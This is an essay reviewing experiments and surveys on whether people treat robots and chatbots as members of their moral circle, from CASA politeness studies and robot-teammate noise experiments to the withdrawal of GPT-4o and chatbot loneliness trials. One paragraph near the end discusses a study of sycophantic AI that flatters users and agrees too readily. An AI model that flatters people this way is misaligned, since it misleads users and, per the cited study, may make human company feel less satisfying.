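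The story resembles an experiment by Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, but most of the details differ. Heyselaar (2023), who later repeated the experiment, describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, including that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. It then gave them a 12-question test, told every student that they had got the same eight right, and praised its own teaching. Afterwards, the students rated the computer on 21 items, including its friendliness and competence.

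| | Foerst's account | The experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Teachers and computer specialists | 30 Stanford undergraduates |
| Program | Deliberately bad lessons for children | Trivia lessons from a computer that praised itself |
| Ratings | Everyone gave three, in different places | Everyone gave one, with ten people in each place |
| Last interviewer | A human with pen and paper | A paper questionnaire |
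| Second computer | People were still fairly polite to it | People were clearly less positive than on the first |

Foerst's version is more dramatic than the experiment because the same people flatter the program and then condemn it. In the experiment, two separate groups of ten rated the computer that had taught them. Those who answered on that computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who answered on an identical computer next door gave it 4.5.

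The lower ratings people gave on the second computer also count against the idea of kinship between computers. Nass, Moon and Carney expected people to be more honest there, as they would be with a third party, and found that they were. If people were even harsher on paper, some politeness might have carried over to the second computer. But that difference would be hard to interpret because, as Heyselaar notes, the original researchers accepted that people may answer differently on paper than on a screen.

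Heyselaar repeated the comparison between the two computers with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands and found no politeness effect, with an average of 5.7 on both computers. She thinks that people in the early 1990s responded socially because they had never met a computer that behaved socially, and that the response wears off as a technology becomes familiar. She cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and liked it less, and felt less close to it, after each conversation.

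This is a problem for Foerst because it suggests that interaction can weaken a bond as well as build one. But Heyselaar tested only an ordinary desktop computer, so her result doesn't show that novelty explains the original finding. The original study had ten people in each group, so its finding may have been a fluke.

Differences between age groups give the novelty explanation some support. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. (CASA, or "computers are social actors", is the theory that grew out of Nass's research.) *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the youngest of 1,530 American adults, aged 18 to 26, anthropomorphised a language model less than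 the older ones did. Growing up with talking machines may make people less inclined to treat them as human.

Heyselaar also considers that her participants may have been polite to both computers. People now assume that machines share data, so they may have thought the first computer would see what they typed into the second. Her figures are consistent with this, because both groups gave about the same rating as the original participants did when they were being polite. Foerst had similarly guessed that the original participants feared the second computer would pass their answers to the first, a belief that would have been odd in the early 1990s but is quite sensible today. Still, Dutch students in 2022 may just have liked the lessons more than Americans did thirty years earlier.

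Even a reliable politeness effect would be weak evidence that people accept a machine as a member of their group. People can be polite to traffic wardens and to callers selling insurance without seeing them as part of it.

### Blue computers and blue people

Foerst's example with the blue and green armbands goes further, because its players end up feeling more solidarity with computers of their own colour than with humans of the other. The closest of Nass's experiments is reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), in which 56 undergraduates each worked with one computer. The students imagined being stranded in a desert and ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by how useful they would be for survival. The computer then gave its own ranking, which always changed the student's order in the same way. If a student put an item second, for example, the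 computer put it fifth. The student and the computer exchanged information about each item, and the student then made a final ranking.

The researchers told half the students that they were on the blue team, with a teammate called the blue computer. They told the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a green computer. Separately, they told half of each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

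Sharing an evaluation with the computer made a large difference. Students who did so felt more like part of a team, thought the computer was more similar to them, and found its information better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Colour had no detectable effect on any of the seven measures.

So the experiment contradicts Foerst's explanation that people came to define their group by the colour code. It also had no humans of the other colour, so nobody could have preferred a computer to them. Foerst may have had another experiment in mind. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review that covers conversational software, similarly says that people think better of a computer when they share a colour with it.

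The experiment also poses a problem for her broader claim. All 56 students received the same information from the computer, but those who shared its fate felt much more like its teammates than the others did, so interaction alone was not enough. Similarly, Cikara and colleagues found that team labels mattered much less among humans when the two teams had to work together. Nass and colleagues conclude that a computer teammate has the same effects as a human one, but none of their participants had a human teammate, so they were comparing their results with earlier research.

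### Sparing a robot at a human's expense

Marlena Fraune is a psychologist who studies groups of humans and robots. In 2017 she and her colleagues reported that people treated robots on their own team better than humans on a competing team, a comparison the 1996 experiment did not make. The robots were hardly lifelike. They were less than a foot tall and shaped like an upside-down cup, with a head and a pair of eyes.

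In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) repeated the experiment with 81 students and different robots. The experimenter divided four students at a time into two teams, each with two humans and two robots, and gave everyone a red or blue armband. Some students had humanoid robots as teammates, one of which introduced itself as Sam and said it looked forward to working with them. Others had wheeled machines that resembled robot vacuum cleaners and could only beep.

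The teams competed to guess the prices of items like couches and watches. After each round, the computer picked a member of the winning team to give a blast of noise to each of the eight players. The blasts ranged from as loud as normal piano practice to as loud as a live rock band, and each player had to receive a different volume. The computer was actually simulating the other players, and nobody heard the loudest blasts.

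The students gave softer blasts to their own team than to the other, and softer ones to humans than to robots. The team mattered more, so they gave softer blasts to their own robots than to the rival humans, even when the robots could only beep. Fraune measured the two effects with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when a factor accounts for more of the variation. It was 0.59 for the team and 0.18 for being human.

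They liked their own robots and the rival humans equally, rating both 5.6 on a seven-point scale, so greater liking for the robots does not explain the louder noise they gave the humans. They also thought the humans had a much greater capacity for pain, pleasure and other feelings, rating it 5.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the robots. (Fraune's text states the reverse, but the averages in her table are clear.) So people can recognise that someone feels more than a machine does and still give him the louder noise because he is on the other side.

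Several features of the experiment make this less alarming than it sounds:

- The experimenter told the students that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for humans. When asked about these particular blasts, the students did not rate the two as differing significantly in how much pain they felt.
- Since every player had to get a different volume, somebody always had to get a loud one. A student who would have preferred to give everyone the softest blast could not do so.
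- The computer made blasts from the rival team louder on average, so some students may have been retaliating. Fraune reports that this difference did not change people's behaviour in an earlier study.

A more basic limitation is that the humans who were treated worse than robots were rivals. Cikara's participants felt less only for rivals, so Fraune's students might have spared an unaffiliated human before their own robot. To test this, she would have needed a ninth player, a human on neither team. The experiment shows that humans can lose their usual advantage over machines when they are rivals, but it doesn't show that people favor a robot teammate over a human stranger.

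The experiment does test Foerst's statement that a group's new members become equal members. When Fraune asked how much the students felt part of a group with each kind of player, the averages on a seven-point scale were:

| Player | Feeling of being a group |
|---|---|
| Human teammate | 5.4 |
| Robot teammate | 4.5 |
| Human rival | 3.7 |
| Robot rival | 3.6 |

The students treated the robots as junior members of the team. The robots' usefulness also seemed to matter, since students who thought their own robots were more useful gave them softer blasts. People may favour a star player on a human team in the same way, so the finding doesn't show that the students saw the robots as tools. But we can't tell from this how they would treat a robot that let the team down.

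Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024), in *Ties That Bind*, found that students in Japan, like American students, favoured the humans and robots on their own team, and that they treated robots more positively than the Americans did. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* describes four experiments in which people competed in a game of reaction times. They felt more empathy for teammates than for rivals and took more pleasure in rivals' misfortunes, and these biases were as strong for robots as for humans. When a rival could be blamed for the misfortune, as the slowest member of a losing team, people took extra pleasure in it only if the rival was human.

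People seem to be less generous to robots when there is no team competition to give them a reason to take the robot's side. *One size fits all?* adapted a psychological test of everyday considerateness between humans by replacing one of the humans with a robot. People were less considerate towards the robot than they are towards humans, even after the researchers changed the setting and materials to suit a robot. This makes it hard to argue that people treat robots as humans by default.

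### A toy called Frank

People can also become reluctant to harm a robot they have never worked with. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that resembles an insect, and then hit it with a mallet. The toy moved around beforehand for some people and stayed still for others. The researchers timed how long people hesitated before striking it.

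Some participants first read that the toy was called Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about a nameless "object" that had been in the laboratory for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building the week before. The rest read no description of the toy.

People hesitated for an average of 5.4 seconds over Frank, 6.1 seconds over the nameless object with a history and 3.5 seconds over the toy without a story. Hesitation times for the two stories did not differ significantly, so a name and a personality were apparently not needed to make people hesitate longer. Movement also made no significant difference overall, although engineers often assume that people respond to robots because of their lifelike movement.

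The stories had a clear effect only when the toy had kept still. People then hesitated for 6.5 seconds if they had read a story and 2.6 seconds if they hadn't. When the toy had moved, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, and the difference was not significant. Darling and colleagues suggest that the toy's simple movements may have disappointed people who had just read about its personality. Some participants also disliked insects and may have found a scuttling toy easier to hit.

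People may hesitate to smash a toy because they sympathize with it or because it looks expensive, so the researchers used a questionnaire to measure how much compassion each participant usually felt for others. Those who scored high hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for those who scored low. When the toy had kept still, more compassionate people hesitated longer only if they had read a story. This is reasonable evidence that the stories worked by evoking sympathy, although waiting about three seconds longer is a small sacrifice.

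A few sentences about the nameless toy's past made people care about it at least as much as watching it run around did. This result fits Foerst's later emphasis on interaction less well than her 2005 remark that being a person means playing a role in the stories people tell. But a story can be false, and a company that sells robots can quickly have one written.

People can feel sorry for a robot and still feel sorrier for a human. In *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, Bushwick reported on experiments in which Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues showed people videos of someone tormenting or cuddling a small green robot, a human dressed in green or a green box. For a study published in 2014, the researchers scanned the brains of 14 people as they watched such videos. They found no difference in brain activity between affection towards the human and affection towards the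 robot. With the violent videos, brain activity indicated more distress on behalf of the human, and the participants' own reports of their feelings agreed.

The study scanned only 14 people, so it could easily have missed a difference in how they responded to humans and robots in the affectionate videos. It therefore doesn't show that the brain responds to a cuddled robot as it does to a cuddled human. The difference in the violent videos matters more for moral concern, because people most need to care about a being when someone is hurting it.

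In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Sari Nijssen and her colleagues had participants imagine a group of people in danger whom they could save by sacrificing one individual, which was either a human, a humanlike robot or an obvious machine. People were less willing to sacrifice a robot when a short story had described it as having thoughts and feelings. This description led some of them, at least in imagination, to let the humans come to harm.

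The participants had no bond with the robot, so this is limited evidence that people will put robots they care about before human strangers. The story described the robot as able to feel, and a person who accepts that has some reason to hesitate even without feeling close to it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people think they owe to a feeling machine than of what the widower would do for his unfeeling one. The participants also didn't have to act on their answers.

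### The loss of GPT-4o

An hour in a laboratory is a poor model of a relationship that lasts for months. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which some people had been talking to every day for more than a year. Users protested immediately, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that people's attachment to particular models seemed different and stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and some users mourned it a second time.

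These users had been offered a newer model but wanted the old one. Foerst describes such people as having a relationship with "a specific hardware", but GPT-4o shows that attachment doesn't require specific hardware, since the model had no body and served millions of people. Each user had their own history of conversations and was familiar with the model's way of replying, and that way of replying disappeared with the model.

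The protests when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o are a poor measure of how common such attachment is, because people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to write about it. A count of angry posts would also combine users who were grieving with users who were only annoyed at losing a tool they had built their work around.

Users' grief over losing GPT-4o is ambiguous evidence of moral concern. A man who misses the model because it comforted him wants it back for his own sake. To show concern for GPT-4o, he would have to mind what happened to it, apart from what he had lost. Some users talked as if OpenAI were killing it, so a few probably did feel such concern, but people can demand access to a companion without looking after its interests. The campaign was also for one model. Many of the protesters complained that GPT-5 was cold by comparison and did not extend their affection to it just because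 it was also an AI.

Whether people believe they are talking to a machine still seems to affect how close they feel at first. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did in first conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. Over a longer period, this knowledge evidently does not prevent some people from becoming deeply attached, since GPT-4o's users knew it was an AI and some still did.

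This seems to conflict with the three-week study in which a chatbot became less likeable with every conversation. The simplest explanation is selection. Researchers asked those participants to keep talking, whereas people bored by GPT-4o could stop, so only those who enjoyed it were still using it after a year. A newer model may also be much more enjoyable to talk to than the chatbot in that study. In either case, interaction gives people a chance to become attached, but many will not.

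### Other people's robots

In surveys, attitudes to AI in general are much cooler than in the farewells to GPT-4o. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view of their own. The median researcher put the chance that such a system already existed at 1%, and the median member of the public at 5%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%.

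In the same survey, the median researcher would need to be 65% confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median for the public was 67%. Most respondents thought the chance that any existing system had subjective experience was far lower, which makes low concern for today's systems easy to understand.

But concern remained limited even when survey respondents were asked to suppose that an AI did have experiences. Support for protecting such systems was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Both groups were divided over whether to protect the systems' welfare for their own sake. They mostly agreed that such an AI should be respected and cared for as pets are, but gave the least support to political rights such as voting. They agreed more strongly that it should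 behave honestly and be accountable for its actions.

Fear is part of the reason. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. The Sentience Institute, which studies who and what people include in the moral circle, found that 48% of the American adults it surveyed in 2023 agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Someone can hold that view and still say good night to her own chatbot, just as a person who is afraid of dogs may love the one she grew up with.

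Researchers at the institute have tested what changes people's attitudes to AI in general. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people. The researchers described a particular AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither, then asked participants about AI in general. Describing the one AI as sentient increased moral consideration for AI in general more than describing it as autonomous did. The autonomous description did more to make AI seem threatening. Neither description consistently affected which policies people supported.

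Concern can spread from one AI to others, but in these experiments it spread through a belief about what an AI can be. The participants had read a description of the system and had no relationship with it. Someone who accepts that one AI can feel has a reason to consider all of them, because the others might feel too. A bond with one AI provides no such reason, just as my affection for my neighbour is no evidence of whether yours deserves my help.

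Fraune's experiment shows how closeness affects people without that belief. Her students spared their robot teammates, but their goodwill did not extend to robots in general. They were still harsher to robots than to humans overall, and they felt no more of a bond with the other team's robots than with its humans. Foerst is right that people accept individuals rather than whole kinds, but she overstates how easily this happens and how equal the new member becomes.

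A long relationship with a robot might affect people differently from a game. After years with a robot, some owners may begin to believe that it has feelings, and that belief could change how they see other robots. To test this, researchers would have to follow people from before they got a robot until long after, and ask them repeatedly about robots they had never met. Comparing owners with non-owners would not be enough, because people who already sympathise with machines are probably more likely to buy a robot.

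A widower who has lived with a robot for ten years may not care about an identical one in the warehouse, because he has no memories of it and it has never greeted him by name. But if he became convinced that his own robot could suffer, he would have a reason to worry about both.

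## Whether concern for robots takes concern away from humans

If the widower starts to worry about the robot in the warehouse, his concern has widened, and this need not take anything away from humans. Critics of social robots think it often will. They fear displacement, the loss of concern, care or resources for humans because they go to robots. A man who spends every evening with a machine is an example of displacement only if he would otherwise have spent those evenings with people. If he would have watched television, no human has lost anything.

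Critics make four separate claims about displacement:

1. People have a fixed sum of concern, so whatever robots receive comes out of the human share.
2. Robots draw attention and money away from people who need them.
3. Easy company with machines weakens relationships between humans.
4. Seeing machines as human-like lowers people's view of human beings.

The claim about relationships has the most evidence, mainly for heavy AI users. Little supports the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, and critics who say robots divert attention and money have mostly offered no evidence. Experiments on how robots affect people's view of humans have found effects in both directions.

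### A fixed sum of concern

Time spent with a robot is time not spent with neighbours, but feeling is not obviously limited in the way time is. A mother who has a second child has less time for the first, but few people would conclude that she loves the first half as much.

In *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017) review research on two opposing forces that they think everyone feels. One pulls concern inwards to family and community, and the other pushes it outwards to strangers, animals and beyond. Both appear early in life. Three-year-olds give more to siblings and friends than to strangers, but they also tell a doll to share toys equally. Ten-month-old babies prefer a character who comforts humans and shoves objects to one who does the reverse.

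If these forces competed for a fixed supply of concern, more for one's own people would always mean less for everyone else. Some studies in the review fit this idea. Close social ties can make it easier for people to dehumanise outsiders, and people reminded of caring for their own group became more hostile to a group that threatened it. But Graham and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that empathy depends on motivation rather than a fixed supply. The card experiments, in which people stopped avoiding empathy once they believed they were good at it, fit that view better.

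Graham and colleagues leave the question open. Much of the evidence that people have a fixed sum of concern comes from groups in conflict, where people may be hostile to outsiders for other reasons. That evidence may not apply to robots, since a robot that reminds the widower to take his pills doesn't give him a reason to fear his neighbours.

An experiment by Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, appears to test directly whether concern for nonhumans takes concern away from humans. They gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" each to divide among 16 categories, which widened from immediate family to people on all continents, then to mammals, plants, rocks and finally all things in existence. Conservatives gave more of their units to humans, while liberals divided theirs more equally between humans and nonhumans. The correlation between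 conservatism and units given to humans was 0.32.

Waytz and colleagues limited each participant to 100 units, so every unit she gave to mammals was one she could not give to her cousins. The limit would have forced this trade-off on anyone, even a person whose concern had no limit. It did not undermine their result about political differences, but it means that the result cannot show whether concern is fixed in amount. The researchers call the limit an artificial constraint, and they ran another version in which 263 people could give out as many units as they liked.

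The political difference remained but was smaller, with a correlation of 0.14. It was also a difference in shares, which always add up to 100% even when the totals are free to vary. Suppose Ann gives 90 units to humans and 10 to animals, while Ben gives 900 to each. Humans get 90% of Ann's units and only 50% of Ben's, although Ben gives them ten times as many. Anyone who looked only at the shares would think Ben cared less about people.

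The totals are more informative. Liberals gave a larger share to nonhumans, but they did not give significantly fewer units to humans. This is weak evidence against a trade-off, because the units are a poor measure of how much anyone cares. They had no agreed size, people gave up nothing by allocating more of them, and people's totals ranged from 10 to a 1 followed by 53 zeros.

Neither version included robots as a category. To find out whether attachment to a robot takes concern away from humans, researchers would have to measure people's concern for human strangers before and after they became attached, without making them divide anything. They would also need a comparison group that received no robot, since people's concern for strangers may change over a year for other reasons.

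### Attention and money

Time and money are limited, so robots could take them from humans even if feeling is unlimited. Joanna Bryson, who wanted engineers to make every robot replaceable, relies on these limits in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she thinks owning robots is acceptable because they need not be persons or be able to suffer. She worries that owners will treat them as companions anyway. She would judge the effect by asking how much time and money someone gives a robot, what that person gives up to do so, and whether everyone affected, including the owner, ends up better or worse off.

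This way of counting can favour the robot. Bryson points out that isolated old people are healthier with a companion animal such as a dog, and she accepts that getting emotionally involved with a robot might sometimes be good for a person and for society. The widower's evenings with the robot take nothing from his neighbours if he would otherwise see nobody. But if he has stopped playing cards with them on Thursdays, they have lost something, and perhaps he has too.

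Bryson has less evidence that people are making bad exchanges of this kind on a large scale. She cites the political scientist Robert Putnam, who documented a steep decline in social ties during the twentieth century. She suggests that radio, television and computer games were using up people's drive to socialise. Her suggestion may be right, but it is a guess about older technologies. She also notes that online social networks had since brought human contact back into electronic entertainment.

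Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, argue that debating the rights of imaginary machines draws the attention of researchers and the public away from what existing AI does to humans. They have in mind software that discriminates in hiring and policing, household devices that collect data on their owners, and the badly paid workers who label images to train AI. They also cite Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user who said in 2019 that a delivery robot had trapped her in the road by blocking the ramp to the pavement. They compare asking whether a ban would infringe the robot's rights to protecting a gun instead of its victim.

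Ackerman's complaint was serious, but the machine was in her way because a company wanted to make deliveries, not because of concern for robots. The company could make them without anyone believing that its robots had rights. The University of Pittsburgh paused its testing of the robots over safety concerns, so in this case her interests evidently counted for more than the robots'.

Birhane and van Dijk claim that discussing robot rights takes attention away from human welfare, but they do not measure how much attention robot rights receive or where it would otherwise go. A philosopher who stopped writing about robots might take up biased hiring software, or might just as easily return to an unrelated topic such as free will. The claim is plausible for a conference with room for ten talks, where each talk about robots excludes another. It is less plausible for public debate as a whole, because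 a newspaper story about a robot may lead readers to other stories about AI.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, compared publications on robot rights and the moral status of AI with publications on reducing bias in AI, and counted the grants and policy documents linked to each.

| | Moral status of AI | Bias in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
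| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Grants per publication | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

They see a "blind spot" here because scholars write as much about the possible moral claims of future machines as about harms that AI already does to people. But funders and governments already give much higher priority to the harms to people, which makes it seem less likely that concern for robots displaces concern for humans. Relative to the number of publications, research on bias has about three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents as research on machines' moral claims.

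These totals cannot show whether bias research would have received even more money if nobody had written about robots. The gap in grants per publication narrowed in the last year of the data, but Karthikeyan and Boudourides attribute this to a fall in funding for bias research after a peak, and they do not trace the lost money to robots. They say their analysis does not demonstrate displacement, though they warn that debates about robot rights could become "a form of moral displacement". To demonstrate displacement, they would need to find funders or journals that had cut work on bias to make room for work on the moral status of machines.

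Replacing human care with machines may threaten resources for humans more seriously than concern for robots does. Foerst mentions that New York State ordered hundreds of companion robots for old people living at home. She thinks it is great if technology can make them less lonely, but she asks why a rich society pays nurses in elderly care so badly that there are too few of them. A government could buy robots to employ fewer nurses even if no official cared what happened to a robot, so persuading the public that robots have no rights would not protect the nurses' jobs or the company they give patients.

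A companion robot displaces human care only if the person would have had more of that care without it. A robot that keeps an old woman company on the six days a week when no nurse would have come adds to her care. But if the state cancels the nurse's weekly visit because she has a robot, she loses that human contact. Records of nurses' visits before and after the robots arrived might distinguish these cases, but the number of robots a state has bought does not.

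### Company that never objects

Foerst also worries that people who use obedient machines such as Alexa and Siri may begin to expect the same obedience from humans. Her most extreme example is a sex robot that caters exactly to its owner's wishes, which might make him forget that sex between humans involves give and take. She writes that such machines "might spoil us" for people with desires of their own, though she blames human egotism rather than the machines.

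Bryson describes a similar temptation. Someone who does something stupid in front of a robot can delete the event from its memory, but a friend would remember it. Someone tired of a robot's company can turn it off without asking its opinion, but a friend might be offended. Bryson fears that people will choose the robot because it is more predictable, even though a friendship would be richer.

Many people have tried AI companionship, but few use it often. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, 33% of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. They mostly used general assistants such as ChatGPT, not companionship apps.

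Two trials published in 2025 followed chatbot users for several weeks: *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, MIT and OpenAI) and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano).

| | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 981 | 183, of whom 155 finished |
| Length | 28 days | 21 days |
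| Minimum daily use | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chatbot | ChatGPT | Replika |
| Randomised | Text or one of two voices, and type of conversation | Chatbot or word games |
| Group without a chatbot | No | Yes |

In the larger trial, people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum, so longer chats may not have caused these differences. For example, a woman whose best friend moved away in the second week would have had fewer people to see and more time for ChatGPT, and would have fitted the pattern even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

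Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot caused these changes. They mention holidays and the change of season as other possible causes.

The randomised comparisons were between typing to a chatbot, talking to one with a neutral voice, and talking to one with a voice designed to be emotionally engaging. People who used the engaging voice socialised slightly more than those who typed, though the difference was not statistically significant. If more human-like chatbots displaced more human company, people who used the engaging voice should have socialised the least. They were also a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, but these advantages faded with longer daily use.

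Even that comparison is not purely randomized, because the researchers adjusted the results for time spent. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. The voice itself affected how long people spent, so the adjustment may hide part of its effect. Average use was also only about five minutes a day, far less than for someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

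Guingrich and Graziano's study gives better evidence of a chatbot's effects, because they assigned half their participants to play games such as Wordle instead of using one. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in their answers to a questionnaire about their relationships and sense of belonging, or in how much they thought the daily task had affected their dealings with family and friends.

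After one week and again after two, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the people playing word games did, but the difference had disappeared by the end. If the chatbot had been satisfying their need for company, and so keeping them away from other people, that wish should have been weaker.

The trial had only 78 people in the chatbot group at the end, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. They were also paid to chat, and people who seek out a companion app may respond differently. Still, there was little sign that Replika was hard to give up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites the follow-up four weeks later, when the word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

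Averages can hide gains for some people and losses for others. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships and tended to think these effects were good. But they were judging the effects themselves, and the questionnaire about relationships and belonging showed no matching improvement. Fang and colleagues found that people who saw ChatGPT as a friend socialised less, while those who thought it was concerned about their feelings socialised more. Neither trial randomised how people saw the chatbot, so their views of it could be a cause or a result of these differences.

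Studies from later in 2026 are less reassuring. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with humans. As with the heavy users of ChatGPT, people may have turned to AI because they had lost contact with others. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the effects named in its title, which one would expect if AI had been displacing human company. But these effects could come from having more free time just as easily as from ending an attachment, since someone who gives up television may also see more of her friends.

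Foerst feared obedience in particular. The nearest thing to a test of her warning is a May 2026 paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. Sycophantic AI flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. If that is what makes human company seem like hard work, a chatbot that sometimes disagreed might do less damage. Companies would then share the blame with human egotism, because they decide how much their products flatter people.

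### Lowering humans by raising machines

A person could keep all his friends and still come to think less of human beings in general. Bryson believes calling machines human "only serves to further devalue real humanity". Birhane and van Dijk make a related complaint about philosophers who compare the exclusion of robots with the past exclusion of slaves and women. They think grouping these people with robots dehumanises the people rather than humanising the robots.

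The philosophers they criticise intend the opposite, since they use the comparison to argue that societies have drawn the boundaries of moral concern too narrowly. How the comparison affects readers is an empirical question. It may only lower their opinion of the philosopher, or it may raise their opinion of robots or lower their opinion of the people in the list.

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill have looked for such an effect in experiments on what they call AI-induced dehumanisation. In one that Guingrich and Graziano describe, people who watched a video of a robot dancing were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched a robot moving objects. Kim and McGill suggest that people who see a human-like mind in a machine come to see machines and humans as more alike, and so begin to think of humans as more like machines.

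*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray (2020), reports six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people that robots were taking over more jobs reduced their prejudice against other human groups. It made them more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives, and in an economic simulation it led them to pay people from different groups more equally. The researchers think that thinking about robots reminded people what all humans have in common, which made the differences between humans seem smaller.

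Both findings can be true. A dancing robot seems to have joined in something human, whereas a robot that may take your job is an outsider. An outsider can make everyone else look more alike. The studies also measured different things. For example, a manager might become less prejudiced about whom he hires but still treat all his employees like machines.

The contrast matters for moral concern because people who care about a robot presumably see it as more like the dancer than the competitor. Kim and McGill's result is therefore the more worrying one for anyone who wants to bring robots into the moral circle. But their participants had watched a video and had not come to care about the robot. They may have learned that something without feelings can look lively, and so begun to trust liveliness a little less as a sign of feelings. Someone who looks after a robot for years might react quite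 differently, but finding out would require a study of such people.

Jackson and his colleagues' result is not entirely comforting either. If people feel more united because robots seem threatening, then some of their concern for one another depends on keeping robots outside the group. That benefit might disappear if people came to like the robots, or if they blamed the loss of their jobs on the humans who had bought the robots.

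### Cruelty to lifelike things

An older argument implies that concern for non-humans can support concern for humans rather than displace it. Kant thought that people have no duties to animals, because animals cannot reason, but that people should be kind to them for the sake of other humans. In his example, a man has his dog shot because it is no longer useful for work. Kant thought that the man wrongs nobody but damages the humane qualities he needs in dealing with people. As Navon (2021) quotes him in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

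Several philosophers apply the argument to robots, which may feel nothing but can act as though they have feelings. A boy who kicks a robot dog while it whimpers gets practice at ignoring whimpers. If that makes him less responsive to a crying child, people have a reason to stop him even though the robot is unharmed. On this view, concern for robots takes no concern away from humans and may help protect them.

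The claim that mistreating robots makes people crueler to humans is the weakest part of the argument. People who are cruel to both may already have been callous. In an experiment with a toy robot called Frank, more compassionate people hesitated longer before hitting it. This suggests that behaviour towards a robot can reveal someone's character, but it does not show that hitting robots changes it. To test that, researchers would have to assign people at random to mistreat robots for some time and then see how they treated humans.

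The robot case also differs from Kant's because the boy may know that the robot dog's whimper is a recording, whereas a man who beats a real dog can hear that it is in pain and carries on regardless. Acting out violence that someone knows isn't real doesn't necessarily make him dangerous to people. Nobody expects an actor's wife to be in danger because he plays Othello and smothers Desdemona every night for months.

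Birhane and van Dijk use Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to discuss belief. In these experiments, participants were told to give painful electric shocks to a man in another room. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but the participants believed they had hurt him, and some were badly shaken. One checked the death notices in the local newspaper because he feared he had killed the man. Birhane and van Dijk compare the robot to the actor, since neither suffers the harm that seems to be taking place. The damage can only be to the person who gives the order or throws the switch, and to a society that gets used to such behaviour.

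Milgram's participants suffered because they had been deceived, but a robot's owner usually has not been. Kant's argument is therefore strongest for people who do not fully keep in mind the difference between a robot and a person, such as small children, or adults who react to a robot's distress before they remember what it is. There may be many such adults, since even the students who had programmed Kismet responded to it socially.

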